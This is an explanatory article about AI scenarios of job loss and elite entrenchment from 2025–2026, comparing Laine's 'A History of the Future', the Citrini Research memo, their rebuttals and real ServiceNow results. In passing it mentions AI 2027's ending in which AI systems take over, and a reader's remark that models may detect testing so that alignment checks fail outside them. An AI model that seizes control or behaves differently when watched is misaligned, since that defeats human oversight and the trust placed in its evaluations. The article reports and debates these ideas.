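# AI Scenarios of Job Loss and Elite Entrenchment, 2025–2026

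## The scenarios and what happens in them

In 2025 and 2026, a handful of bloggers, investors and policy writers published detailed stories about the next few years in which AI does what its owners ask and a great many people are harmed anyway. People lose their salaries, markets fall, or governments no longer need their citizens. These stories belong to a genre that has grown up around AI, the dated scenario, which describes the future as a sequence of events with dates. The author presents the scenario as something that could happen, and may or may not think it is the most likely outcome.

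A dated scenario contains several hundred claims, while a forecast that gives some event a 30% chance by 2030 contains only one. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true as written, but the details also let a reader see how one event should lead to the next and point to the step that looks wrong.

*AI 2027* made the form widely known. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit founded by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and about a million people visited it in the first few weeks. It describes claims about the future as often frustratingly vague and tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Kokotajlo had attempted this in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. When he announced *AI 2027*, he said he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost any mental work)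 but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *AI 2027* is about losing control of AI, and in the darker of its two endings, AI systems take over by 2030.

The team did not present the dates as its best estimate. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the team, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members expected slower progress, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. It also names two earlier writers of such scenarios, including a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L, whose story came out some weeks before and is not about machines seizing power.

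His scenario is economy-centred, meaning that the main harm comes through jobs, markets and ownership while AI stays under its owners' control. Everything a country produces in a year becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part of that income paid to workers, and the rest goes mainly to owners of capital such as shares, buildings, machines and data centres. Suppose a firm adds $100 of value, pays its staff $60 and keeps $40. If it replaces half the staff with software that costs $5 and output stays the same, it pays $30 in wages and keeps $65, so labour's share has halved. Aggregate demand is all spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Salaried workers spend most of what they earn, while wealthy shareholders spend a smaller part of their income, so a falling labour share can hold down household spending. Whether it also reduces aggregate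 demand depends on what the owners do with their gains, because a company that builds a data centre is spending too. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to routine use across firms and households, and it usually takes much longer than invention. A model that can do an accountant's work in a demonstration doesn't affect accountants until firms buy it, connect it to their records and trust it to prepare tax returns.

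### *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote an essay series under his full name, published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) as L Rudolf L. It appeared in three parts on his blog, No Set Gauge, and he combined them into a single post on 17 February 2025. He calls the scenario "deliberately extremely specific", and it includes model names, prices, election results and a robot plumber in Arizona. He invented the products it attributes to real companies (o6, o7, Claude Epic).

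In Laine's scenario, researchers solve the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, in the first few years. By 2027 they can train a model either to accept or to resist further training that would change its goal. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can take a test model determined to write a sad novel and adjust its internals so that it is equally determined to write a happy one. People in the field come to think that misuse will be the harder problem. The blog Astral Codex Ten summed up the story as "Extremely slow takeoff, assumes alignment will be solved", in a passage preserved on a wiki page titled *L Rudolf L*.

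Some readers objected to this. One commented that models may soon be able to tell when researchers are testing them, so a technique that passes the tests could still fail outside them. Another thought the passage merely announced that the problem was solved, which left little to discuss. This is fair criticism of a forecast, since Laine gives no mechanism beyond "promising empirical work". But with a rogue AI ruled out, whatever goes wrong afterwards has to come from people, firms and states.

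**2025–2027.** In Laine's account, AI affects programmers first because coding is digital and valuable, has plenty of training data, gives a clear signal of success, and is familiar to the AI companies. AI tools already made programmers perhaps 10% to 50% faster at pure software tasks in 2024. By 2026 writing code "looks solved", and by 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars and a very complicated program between $100 and $10,000. Many amateurs start making software, and high-school students build near-identical copies of Windows in a month because they wanted one extra feature. Software prices fall, and investors grow nervous about companies that depend on subscriptions.

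Laine's scenario has almost no mass firings at this point. The big technology companies add staff, partly to flatter their managers and partly to direct the AI coders. Elsewhere, managers without technical training avoid layoffs because they are afraid of breaking systems they do not understand, and those with training avoid them because they do not want smaller teams. These firms stop hiring instead. New software engineers find almost no jobs, and other offices take on fewer beginners because existing staff can use AI to absorb the extra work. Laine describes the people who lose out as "a small group of nerdy, elite-coded, low-voting-rate youngsters", whom politicians have no need to worry about.

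The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is even wider outside software. By the end of 2025, AI is technically capable of holding remote doctor's appointments and doing most legal work. But in 2026 only Singapore and Estonia try AI appointments at any significant scale, and laws in many countries protect lawyers from being replaced. Late that year OpenAI releases o6. Many people in Silicon Valley declare it to be AGI and predict the immediate end of office work, but it turns out to be unreliable at using computers and weak at long tasks. Disappointment with o6 and the threat that cheap code poses to the large technology companies set off a market correction near the end of 2026, which lasts a few months. By 2027 the more forward-looking politicians have begun to realise, in private, that a shrinking population does the nation no harm once AI does the economy's work.

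**2027–2030.** The models keep improving, but most people can no longer tell. OpenAI's o7 does a good deal of office work on its own for $500 a month. By the time it arrives, earlier tools built as fixed chains of AI prompts have already taken over the routine digital tasks, so much of the obvious work is gone before there are agents that could replace a whole worker. Few people lose their jobs in this earlier shift, which Laine calls "Economy 2.0". Office staff work shorter hours and spend them supervising AIs and playing politics. Managers like keeping their headcount, and profits let them justify it.

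The change in who prospers is sharper. By late 2027 one dollar buys what an outstanding programmer could do in a day in 2020, so technical talent is no longer scarce, and the advantage shifts from gifted dropouts with an idea to people with money. A wealthy individual or a corporate department spends $100,000 a year on AI credits to run a large number of autonomous companies that look for gaps in the market. Laine's example of a success is a system through which caterers bid to supply lunches to a dozen schools in Brazil. Most of these ventures fail, a few bring in tens of thousands of dollars each, and the portfolio returns slightly more than the stock market, by a margin that shrinks each year. The AI companies themselves prosper most. In 2028 OpenAI is worth about $10 trillion, level with Microsoft, and Anthropic and Alphabet are worth about $3 trillion each. Nobody has a clear idea of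 what people should do in the coming economy, but the leaders and researchers at these companies are multimillionaires, so the question "doesn't feel pressing to any of them".

Voters in 2028 can imagine the end of white-collar work but have not yet experienced it. One wing of the Democratic party wants laws that keep a human "in the loop" in many corporate and government functions. Critics say these people will rubber-stamp machine output and collect a salary. The cleverer supporters reply that this is the aim, because it leads to something like a universal basic income with little disruption. A strong economy helps the Republicans win. The European Union passes a milder version of the law. By 2028, software in China checks almost every digital message and AI reviews the suspicious ones, which makes organised dissent online practically impossible. China has been selling the system abroad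 since 2027.

Laine also has to explain why AI that writes its own successors does not lead to runaway progress. In the story, Anthropic has superhuman AI researchers by 2028, but they must wait for experiments that need enormous computing power, and they show no superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. One reader calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after such researchers. Laine answered that progress in his story never slows. After about 2028 the models keep getting cleverer, but people stop noticing because "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". They disagree about how much of the world's work is limited by intelligence and how much by steel, permits and laboratory time, which no scenario can settle.

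**2030–2040.** By the start of the 2030s, office workers in rich countries are supervisors in name only. They attend a short team meeting, check on the AIs, approve the decisions that a law or contract requires a person to approve, and run out of work after a few hours. OpenAI has laid off almost all of its employees by 2030, but few firms follow. Some that try discover that they depended on an employee no one had noticed, and others face online mobs or worse. Most firms are profitable enough to keep their staff, but they do not replace people who retire, and they immediately replace foreign contractors with AI because voters at home do not object. The first to lose out are therefore the countries that export services, especially India and the Philippines, and young people in rich countries.

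Robots take over manual work within a few years of that. Manufacturers ship about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, which do the work of some 80 million people because they work longer hours. By 2034 robots can in principle do all construction, farm work, plumbing, assembly and electrical repair, and the main limits on them are energy, materials, land and regulation. The robots shipped in 2035 do the work of about 1.1 billion people.

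America responds by helping citizens own robot businesses. In the months before the 2032 election, about a hundred thousand people lose their jobs directly to robots, while influencers spread alarm. The Democrats offer retraining and new ceremonial roles in the bureaucracy. The Republicans offer ownership, narrowly win, and pass the PROSPER Act in 2033. The act works like the rules for car dealerships, in that robot makers may not sell household services directly to the public. "Ordinary Americans" can borrow to buy robots and apply for a local licence to hire them out. In Laine's example, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, buys ten plumbing robots with a government loan. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the planning and the accounts. Smith does very little, but he is a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

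The scheme goes wrong because the robots are all much the same. Open competition would drive profits to zero, so licence holders scramble to capture whoever grants the licences. The winners are usually those who started with the best connections and the most money. Only a small fraction of the population ends up owning anything that produces an income, and ambitious people try to marry into those families. By the mid-2030s social mobility has almost disappeared worldwide. A national elite of politicians, billionaires and senior advisers still feels some duty towards everyone else, but this weakens over the decade because its members "start feeling in their bones" that their power no longer depends on the public.

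Other countries do worse. By 2036 nearly everyone in the European Union lives on state payments distributed through a patronage network too complicated for an unaided human to understand. In most poor countries the robots go to the elite and the state, and cheap military drones and constant surveillance remove the threat of rebellion. Laine calls this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which states that live off oil or minerals tend to neglect their people. North Korea lets a large part of its population starve and sterilises the rest, apart from about 10,000 officials. India, Bangladesh and Brazil close their borders to almost all trade and ban robots and neural networks. After an internal struggle, the Chinese Communist Party commits to ensuring that there are always at least one billion Han Chinese, free to have children and with a standard of living of around $40,000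 a year, under its permanent control.

By 2040 the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level. From 2036 the robot workforce grows 5 to 7.5-fold each year, doubling every four or five months. Most of the output goes into rivalry between America and China, status contests among the rich, and AI activity that the nominal owners barely notice. Medicine can cure any disease. Almost all Americans are reasonably well off, but billions of people elsewhere are still poor, and Laine thinks it would be hard to get governments to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. He adds that the total is so large that even this share should be enough to make everyone materially comfortable within a few years.

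Nobody rebels against the humans, but they no longer decide anything important. The owners watch their wealth grow without understanding how, and have no reason to stop it. In the closing passage, a thousand people give instructions to a thousand AIs and the AIs obey, but the outcome depends less on anyone's wishes than on "what propagates fastest". One reader could not see why people would need to understand their world if their AIs were fully helpful. Another argued that one can survive by replicating fast without being the fastest, and that a great many values are compatible with replicating fast. Laine called this a good point, but added that more intelligence also makes competition tighter and leaves less room to deviate from whatever wins. He said he could see plausible arguments for either extreme, total competition or permanent lock-in. The reader replied that the resources needed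 to preserve one's values would be negligible compared with the size of the AI economy, however tight the competition.

In the same exchange he said that the Americans and Chinese in his scenario are kept alive and fed after they stop being useful mostly because of how their leaders see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as heirs to a civilisation. He compared this to the rise of the British anti-slavery movement, which on one historian's account owed more to Britons' idea of themselves as a liberal people than to concern for the enslaved. This protection is weak, and the fate of the North Koreans in his scenario shows what can happen without it.

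### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

A year later, two investors told a much faster story in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026 and written as a memo to investors looking back from June 2028. James Van Geelen is chief executive of Citrini Research, which publishes commentary on share picking and global markets, and Alap Shah is an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida. Neither works for a large financial firm, as eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* points out.

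Citrini's scenario begins with a boom in late 2026. According to Invezz's *S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028* (2026), the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq has passed 30,000, because companies are widening their margins and putting the profits back into AI. Measured national output grows fast, but Citrini calls much of it "Ghost GDP" because it "never circulates through the real economy". By early 2027 ordinary consumers have AI agents that compare prices and cancel subscriptions for them, and businesses that profited from customers' impatience lose income. Professionals who have lost their jobs drive for Uber or compete for other low-paid service work, and wages fall there too. Prosperous households cut their spending. Loans to software companies go bad, and in Fortune's (2026) retelling the trouble then spreads to the $13 trillion mortgage market, because borrowers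 with excellent credit scores no longer have the incomes their lenders relied on. Lower interest rates can calm the credit markets but cannot stop AI from replacing office workers, and a government that mainly taxes wages loses revenue just as more households need its help. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its 2026 peak.

The preface to OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", improbable but very bad outcomes. The memo ends by returning to February 2026, when the spiral has not properly started. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a special issue of Linas's newsletter on financial technology, attributed to the memo an 821-point move in the Dow Jones index, a fall of nearly 13% in IBM's shares and a 9% fall in those of the investment firm KKR. Commentators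 who name the cause of one day's trading are usually guessing, so those figures are better evidence of how widely people were discussing the memo than of its effect on the market.

Laine and Citrini differ on how soon managers fire people. In Laine's scenario, managers keep their staff for years out of fear, vanity and inertia, and unemployment becomes an election issue in 2032. Because salaries are still coming in, spending never collapses, and the US economy grows by 5% a year in 2031 and 2032. Ordinary people lose their standing slowly, as they work in meaningless jobs and their children cannot find work. In Citrini's scenario, managers cut staff as soon as they can and spend the savings on more AI, so the crisis is already at its height in mid-2028. The US has a financial crash, and the memo ends before it is clear who rules afterwards.

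### Related texts and replies

Laine also wrote about the "intelligence curse" outside the story, in an essay series published in April 2025 with Luke Drago, who had commented on drafts of the scenario. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that rulers and firms who draw their wealth from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. The series is an argument rather than a dated scenario, and it ends with proposals, including the spread of decentralised technology that keeps people economically relevant. In the announcement of the series, L Rudolf L (2025) writes that the race to automate all work means "you'll lose your job".

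The Citrini memo's preface refers readers to two companion pieces by Shah. An essay by Matt Shumer, another AI entrepreneur, went viral the same month. He writes in the present and in his own voice to warn about what AI will do to office work, and does not tell a story with dated events.

Replies to Citrini's memo came within days, and some borrowed its title. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on 24 February, moving the year back to the present. It answers the memo with current economic data rather than a scenario of its own, and Fortune (2026) described it as a systematic debunking. Linas set the date seven years later than Citrini did.

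*Europe 2031* describes Europe's slide into irrelevance as others build and own AI. It follows two invented people from January 2025 onwards: Caroline Dubois, a French policy worker in Brussels, and Christian Vogt, a German founder who has moved his AI company to Silicon Valley. It opens with a scene from late in the story, in which six people in Washington are deciding Europe's fate while Dubois waits down the corridor, suspecting that nothing she said will matter. The harm falls on a whole region that has lost its bargaining power, much as it falls on the European Union in Laine's 2030s.

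| Text | Author | Date | Period covered | Form and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | L Rudolf L (Rudolf Laine) | February 2025 | 2025–2040 | Dated scenario; obedient AIs run everything, a few owners hold the wealth, most people are dependants |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 2025 to about 2030 | Dated scenario; AI takeover in the darker of two endings |
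| *The Intelligence Curse* | Drago and Laine | April 2025 | No dates | Essay series; ends in proposals for keeping people economically relevant |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Citrini Research and Shah | 22 February 2026 | Late 2026 to June 2028 | Memo from the future; 10.2% unemployment, shares down 38% |
| Two companion pieces to the memo | Shah | By February 2026 | – | Companion essays |
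| Viral essay on AI and office work | Shumer | February 2026 | The present | Warning in the author's own voice; no dated story |
| *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Flight, Citadel Securities | 24 February 2026 | The present | Rebuttal from current economic data |
| *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* | Linas | After 22 February 2026 | 2035, by its title | Newsletter reply to the memo |
| *Europe 2031* | – | Undated | From January 2025 | Dated scenario with invented characters; Europe's fate is in the hands of six people in Washington |

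## How fast AI spreads through firms

Laine's and Citrini's stories feature similar AI by 2028, but his describes a slow decline and theirs a crash because firms act at different speeds once a machine can do something more cheaply. In Citrini's account, firms act at once because they think waiting will ruin them.

### Software vendors and their customers

Citrini's chain of events begins in late 2025 with a sudden improvement in coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct software over many steps. A competent developer using one could take only weeks to copy the main functions of a product from a mid-sized vendor of "software as a service" (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription. The copy has faults, but it is good enough that an executive facing a $500,000 renewal starts to consider building the software in-house.

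Companies set their 2026 software budgets in late 2025, before most buyers knew what the agents could do, so Citrini places the turning point at the mid-year reviews of 2026. In its example, a vendor expects a Fortune 500 purchasing manager to accept the usual 5% price rise. The manager says he has been talking to OpenAI about having its engineers replace the product, and the vendor renews at a 30% discount, though nobody has built a replacement. Linas, who rejects the memo's timetable, finds this anecdote believable, since a seller has to take the threat seriously if the buyer thinks the replacement might work.

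Smaller vendors such as Monday.com and Asana do worse, as investors expected. Citrini uses ServiceNow to show that "systems of record", where a company keeps its authoritative data, are also vulnerable, though the same investors had thought them safe. Large companies run their IT requests, staff queries and customer-service cases through ServiceNow's software. Once coding is cheap, every vendor can add every feature, so vendors with similar products compete on price, and newcomers without their existing costs undercut them. ServiceNow also charges for each user. A client that dismisses 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences, even if it likes the product, so layoffs that raise the client's profits also reduce ServiceNow's revenue.

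In Citrini's scenario, ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Citrini generalizes that the companies most threatened by AI adopt it most aggressively. Historically, threatened companies have usually done the opposite. Kodak and Blockbuster, for example, stuck with their existing businesses and lost to newcomers. Citrini's software companies act differently because their shares have fallen 40–60%, their boards want answers, and cutting staff is the one thing they can do quickly.

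Citrini's memo gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI bill quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. Citrini therefore thinks a weak economy would not slow the spread of AI, since firms in trouble would buy it to save money. Linas replies that a company that has lost a fifth of its revenue cuts its AI budget along with everything else.

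### Shopping agents and middlemen

In Citrini's scenario, shopping agents start to spread when the makers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, release a free one. Within weeks, every major AI assistant has something similar. The agents work in the background without waiting for instructions, and small versions cost little to use because they run on phones. By March 2027, the median American uses 400,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day, ten times as many as at the end of 2026.

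In the memo's scenario, insurers then lose the 15–20% of premiums that they earned from people who renewed without shopping around. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3% of the price to less than 1% in the big cities. Coding agents let dozens of small firms launch delivery apps that pass 90–95% of the fee to the driver, and AI shopping agents check all of these apps, whereas people open DoorDash out of habit. Finally, the AI agents avoid the 2–3% that card companies and banks take from each purchase by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, which costs a fraction of a cent. In the memo's April 2027, Mastercard reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed to 3.4% from 5.9% a quarter earlier.

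Linas thinks Citrini confuses copying an app with copying the business behind it. A developer can copy DoorDash's software in weeks, but DoorDash depends on having enough restaurants, drivers and customers in the same district to keep the drivers busy, and a coding agent can't supply those. An agent looking for a cheap flight would have to query the comparison sites that already have deals with airlines, so those sites would keep the business. Paying by stablecoin would require nearly all merchants to accept it, most consumers to hold it, and regulators to let software spend people's money. Card users also like being able to reverse a fraudulent charge.

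These objections apply to some businesses on Citrini's list more than others. Forgotten subscriptions and insurance renewed without comparing prices bring in money only because customers aren't paying attention, and an AI agent that checks these bills would end that. Delivery and card payments depend on a physical network or a guarantee that somebody has to provide, so the memo's eighteen months looks far too short for them.

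### Reasons for a slower spread

Laine's scenario spreads AI slowly because of cautious managers, licensing laws and unreliable models. His managers can be timid and vain because profits are high, but Citrini's can't because their firms have lost half their market value. The two scenarios therefore differ on how hard investors and competitors push firms, and a reader could accept Laine's account for a profitable bank and Citrini's for a struggling software company.

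Linas adds practical reasons to expect slow adoption. A large company that replaces an important vendor with its own system needs legal, security and compliance reviews, and has to connect the new system to its existing ones and maintain it for years. An executive has to approve the project, and their career suffers if it fails. Citrini's scenario requires firms to notice the agents, evaluate them and act within one budget cycle. Linas expects that some will and most won't. He points out that online shopping began in 1995 but didn't reach 5% of American retail sales until 2010, or 11% until 2019. Smartphones took about five years to reach most of their market, and they didn't require companies to change their IT.

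Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the adoption and diffusion of those products, because each stage moves at its own pace. A better model can appear every few months, but a product based on it still has to be shown to work in real use, and firms then have to reorganise around it. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about forty years, because owners had to redesign the factory floor and train people to work in it. They expect AI to spread most slowly in fields like medicine, where mistakes do serious harm.

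In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they wrote that "normal" does not mean small or predictable. That November, they and members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint piece agreeing that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it came soon. Citrini's scenario assumes that such AI is close, with agents smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2028. But the *AI 2027* team and its best-known critics expect much the same from the models of 2026, and neither side expects what Citrini describes for that summer.

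The electricity comparison is weak in one respect, because an owner had to build a new factory to benefit from electric motors, while a firm can get AI agents through software it already rents. ServiceNow (2026) said in its third-quarter 2026 results that its customers' use of AI agents in live operations had grown more than 13-fold in a year. This is a vendor's own number with no starting level attached, so use may have grown from a very low level, but it does suggest that installation will not take forty years.

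### Citadel's reply: the S-curve and the price of compute

Citadel Securities (2026) published Frank Flight's reply to the memo two days after the memo appeared. Flight argues that even if AI speeds up its own development, the firms buying it still need organisational change, energy and regulatory approval. New technologies have usually followed an S-curve. Adoption is slow and expensive at first, speeds up as costs fall and supporting equipment appears, and then levels off because the remaining firms have the least to gain. People who look at the steep middle of the curve tend to assume that the rapid growth will continue.

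The standard formula for an S-curve is A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where A is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the speed. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths takes about 4.4/r years. If Citrini's firms do this in two years, r has to be about 2.2, which is very fast, but the formula allows it. Growth on an S-curve always slows eventually, but it may not slow until most offices have changed. Flight's case therefore depends on the historical record, in which r has been small.

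Flight also used current data from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks working-age Americans whether they use generative AI and how often. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results. Flight looked at the share of people who used AI for work every day, rather than the share who had used it at all. He reasoned that growth in daily use would be accelerating if displacement were imminent, but he found daily use "unexpectedly stable".

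The survey is good evidence against a wave of replacement already under way in February 2026. It is weaker evidence about Citrini's mechanism, because it counts the people who use AI, not how much work the AI does. A programmer who used to ask a chatbot for snippets and now supervises five agents counts as one daily user in both cases, and someone who loses a job to an agent is no longer counted among people using AI at work. The survey was also taken before the mid-year reviews, when the buyers in Citrini's scenario first act.

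Flight's most original objection is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take orders of magnitude more computing than firms now use, which would push up the price of compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on). Where compute costs more than a person, firms will keep the person. Citrini instead assumes that agents keep getting cheaper. It describes a Claude agent that does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. At those figures, the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper, so Flight's limit matters only if the true cost of doing the whole job is far higher than a monthly subscription.

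In April, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. A task ten times as complex would take a hundred times the compute, which would use up the entire 75-fold margin. Much depends on how one measures complexity, but a year of a product manager's work plausibly takes more compute than a flat-rate subscription covers. Flight also wrote that markets had underestimated how much compute AI adoption requires.

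By August the market for compute looked a little easier. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) charts prices for two widely used Nvidia chips and shows some "backwardation", meaning that buyers could book computing time six months ahead for less than the current price, so traders were not betting that the shortage would keep getting worse. The note also argues that the price per token is the wrong thing to watch, because better models cost more per token and firms care about the cost of a finished piece of work. The cost objection is therefore sound in principle, but it is unclear how soon cost would stop a firm from replacing someone.

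### What firms did in 2026

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that about 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% said yes to the same question in July 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI, these figures imply an r of about 0.38 in the formula above. Adoption would then take nearly twelve years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms, and would reach 50% in late 2029.

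Two readings are too few for a forecast, and the survey is biased towards small businesses because it counts a bakery with six staff as much as a bank with sixty thousand. It also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its call centre. The first movers in Citrini's scenario are Fortune 500 companies, whose use of AI might not show up at all in figures for all businesses.

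The consulting firm McKinsey surveys managers about AI every year and covers these companies better. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That is quick growth, and Citrini is closer to the truth than Flight on the number of firms trying agents. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. In Citrini's memo, the first layoffs widen margins at once, and the extra profit pays for the next round of AI. If most companies see no gain in profit, they have no extra profit to spend on that next round. These are managers' own estimates, however, and a company can be slow to notice a saving spread over many departments.

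Coding, where Citrini's chain begins, shows a similar gap between effort and result. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it, so ServiceNow's competitors have probably not multiplied as fast as the code has. The study is weaker evidence about in-house copies, because a company that builds a tool to escape a subscription may never release it publicly.

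### Checking the ServiceNow prediction

Citrini dated one step in its scenario precisely enough to check. The memo contains an invented Bloomberg headline from October 2026 about ServiceNow's third quarter. In it, growth in net new annual contract value slows to 14% from 23%, the company announces it will cut 15% of its workforce, and its shares fall 18%. Net new annual contract value is the yearly revenue from contracts added during a period, minus the yearly revenue lost to cancellations.

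Investors had worried for some time that firms would use AI agents to build their own tools, a fear nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse". By the time ServiceNow published its results for the end of 2025, its shares had lost about half their value in a year, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben, even though subscription revenue was up 21%. In July, Fortune (2026) called the company "Exhibit A" for the SaaSpocalypse and reported that the stock fell another 6.5% in one day on news of a planned OpenAI product for businesses.

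The real third-quarter results came out on 28 October 2026.

| | Citrini's invented headline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contract growth | Net new annual contract value grows 14%, down from 23% | Twelve-month backlog grows 21%; company forecasts 18.5% for the next quarter |
| Job cuts | 15% of the workforce | A "low single-digit" percentage in July, another round of undisclosed size in November |
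| Share price | Down 18% | Down 18% that evening, down 27% by the next day's close |

Citrini was, if anything, too cautious about ServiceNow's share price. The stock fell 18% in after-hours trading (Asianet Newsable, *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss*, 2026) and closed the next day at $109.67, down 26.95% (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*, 2026). That was its worst day since it went public in 2012. Its previous largest one-day loss, about 18%, had come that April (finanzen.at, *ServiceNow Stock Just Plunged More Than 20% in a Single Day*, 2026). Other software companies also fell, with early losses of 6% for Salesforce and 5% for Workday (Moadel, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*, 2026).

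ServiceNow's quarter was good by most measures. Subscription revenue rose 21%, and the company raised its target for the annual value of its AI contracts to $1.7 billion, from $1 billion at the start of the year. But it forecast slower growth in its backlog, the contracted revenue due within the next twelve months. finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) explains that this concerned investors because revenue growth usually slows after the backlog starts growing more slowly than revenue.

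The fall from 21% to 18.5% is not directly comparable with Citrini's fall from 23% to 14%, because the first is growth in the backlog, a running total, and the second is growth in the amount added to it. Suppose a backlog of $100 grows 21% a year, adding $21 in the first year and $25.41 in the second. If growth slips to 18.5% in the second year, the backlog adds only $22.39, so growth in the additions falls from 21% to less than 7%. ServiceNow's real figures are messier, since it had also bought companies with contracts of their own, but the forecast is compatible with a slowdown on Citrini's scale.

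The match is weakest on the cause. Gina Mastantuono, ServiceNow's chief financial officer, said that some customers had renewed early, in the third quarter, which left less for the fourth, and that the company was giving extra help with large AI projects and booking it outside subscription revenue. Earnings per share under standard accounting fell to $0.27 from $0.48, partly because of acquisition costs, chiefly for the security firm Armis. A Citi analyst told CNBC that investors were impatient with a new team of engineers who build AI tools inside client companies, according to UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026). None of these accounts includes a large customer that left to build its own software, or one that cancelled licences because it had dismissed the people who used them, though managers have good reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

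ServiceNow is also moving away from per-user pricing, on which Citrini's licence mechanism depends. UC Today's *ServiceNow Q1 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, said in the spring that half of the company's net new business no longer came from charging per user. Customers pay instead for what they use, measured in tokens or connections to other systems. A client with fewer employees and more agents might pay more. Older contracts still expose the company to its customers' layoffs, and a vendor whose customers are cutting staff has an obvious motive to change how it charges.

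Citrini's 15% cut would have affected about 4,500 people. According to IBTimes UK's *'I Worked Late. Woke Up Fired'* (2026), ServiceNow told reporters that the July round affected a "low single-digit" percentage of its staff, and nearly 300 of those jobs were in California. Another round in November affected staff in Britain, India and the United States. People Matters' *ServiceNow layoffs hit UK, US and India as company restructures workforce* (2026) puts severance costs for the first nine months of the year at $167 million, up from $53 million a year earlier. In its filing, the company attributes the programme to "AI-driven efficiencies" and a shift towards skills it needs more.

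Even so, the total number of employees barely changed. ServiceNow began 2026 with about 29,000 people and had 30,000 in the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ServiceNow cuts nearly 300 jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026), and it planned to finish the year where it started. In December, McDermott said that the company would normally have hired about 6,000 people and taken on another 3,500 through acquisitions, but that AI had made those additions unnecessary (People Matters, *ServiceNow CEO Bill McDermott says AI helped company avoid adding 9,500 employees*, 2026). His company sells AI agents, so he has reason to give AI the credit. If he is even half right, the company Citrini chose as its example behaved more like the firms in Laine's 2026, which keep roughly the staff they have and stop hiring.

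## Which jobs go, and what the labour data show

A company that keeps its staff but stops hiring harms people who have never worked there, most of them young. Drago and Laine treat this hiring freeze as the first step in a longer process they call pyramid replacement.

### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine picture a large office-based firm as a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Because some juniors are promoted, others leave, and older staff retire, the firm has to recruit new graduates every year. It gives them its simplest tasks, partly because somebody has to do them and partly because that is how future managers learn the business. If an AI system can do those tasks, the firm can recruit fewer graduates and shrink without dismissing anyone.

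Drago and Laine describe six stages in which AI replaces a firm's staff. In the first, the firm hires fewer beginners. In the second, as better systems arrive, it hires none and cuts recruitment one level up. In the third, the remaining juniors slow the AI down, but dismissing them would look bad, so many firms wait for a recession or a poor quarter to use as an excuse. By the fourth stage AI performs almost every role, and by the fifth only the top executives remain. In the last stage, which they call their most speculative, the boards of a few firms decide that AI runs the company better than its executives do.

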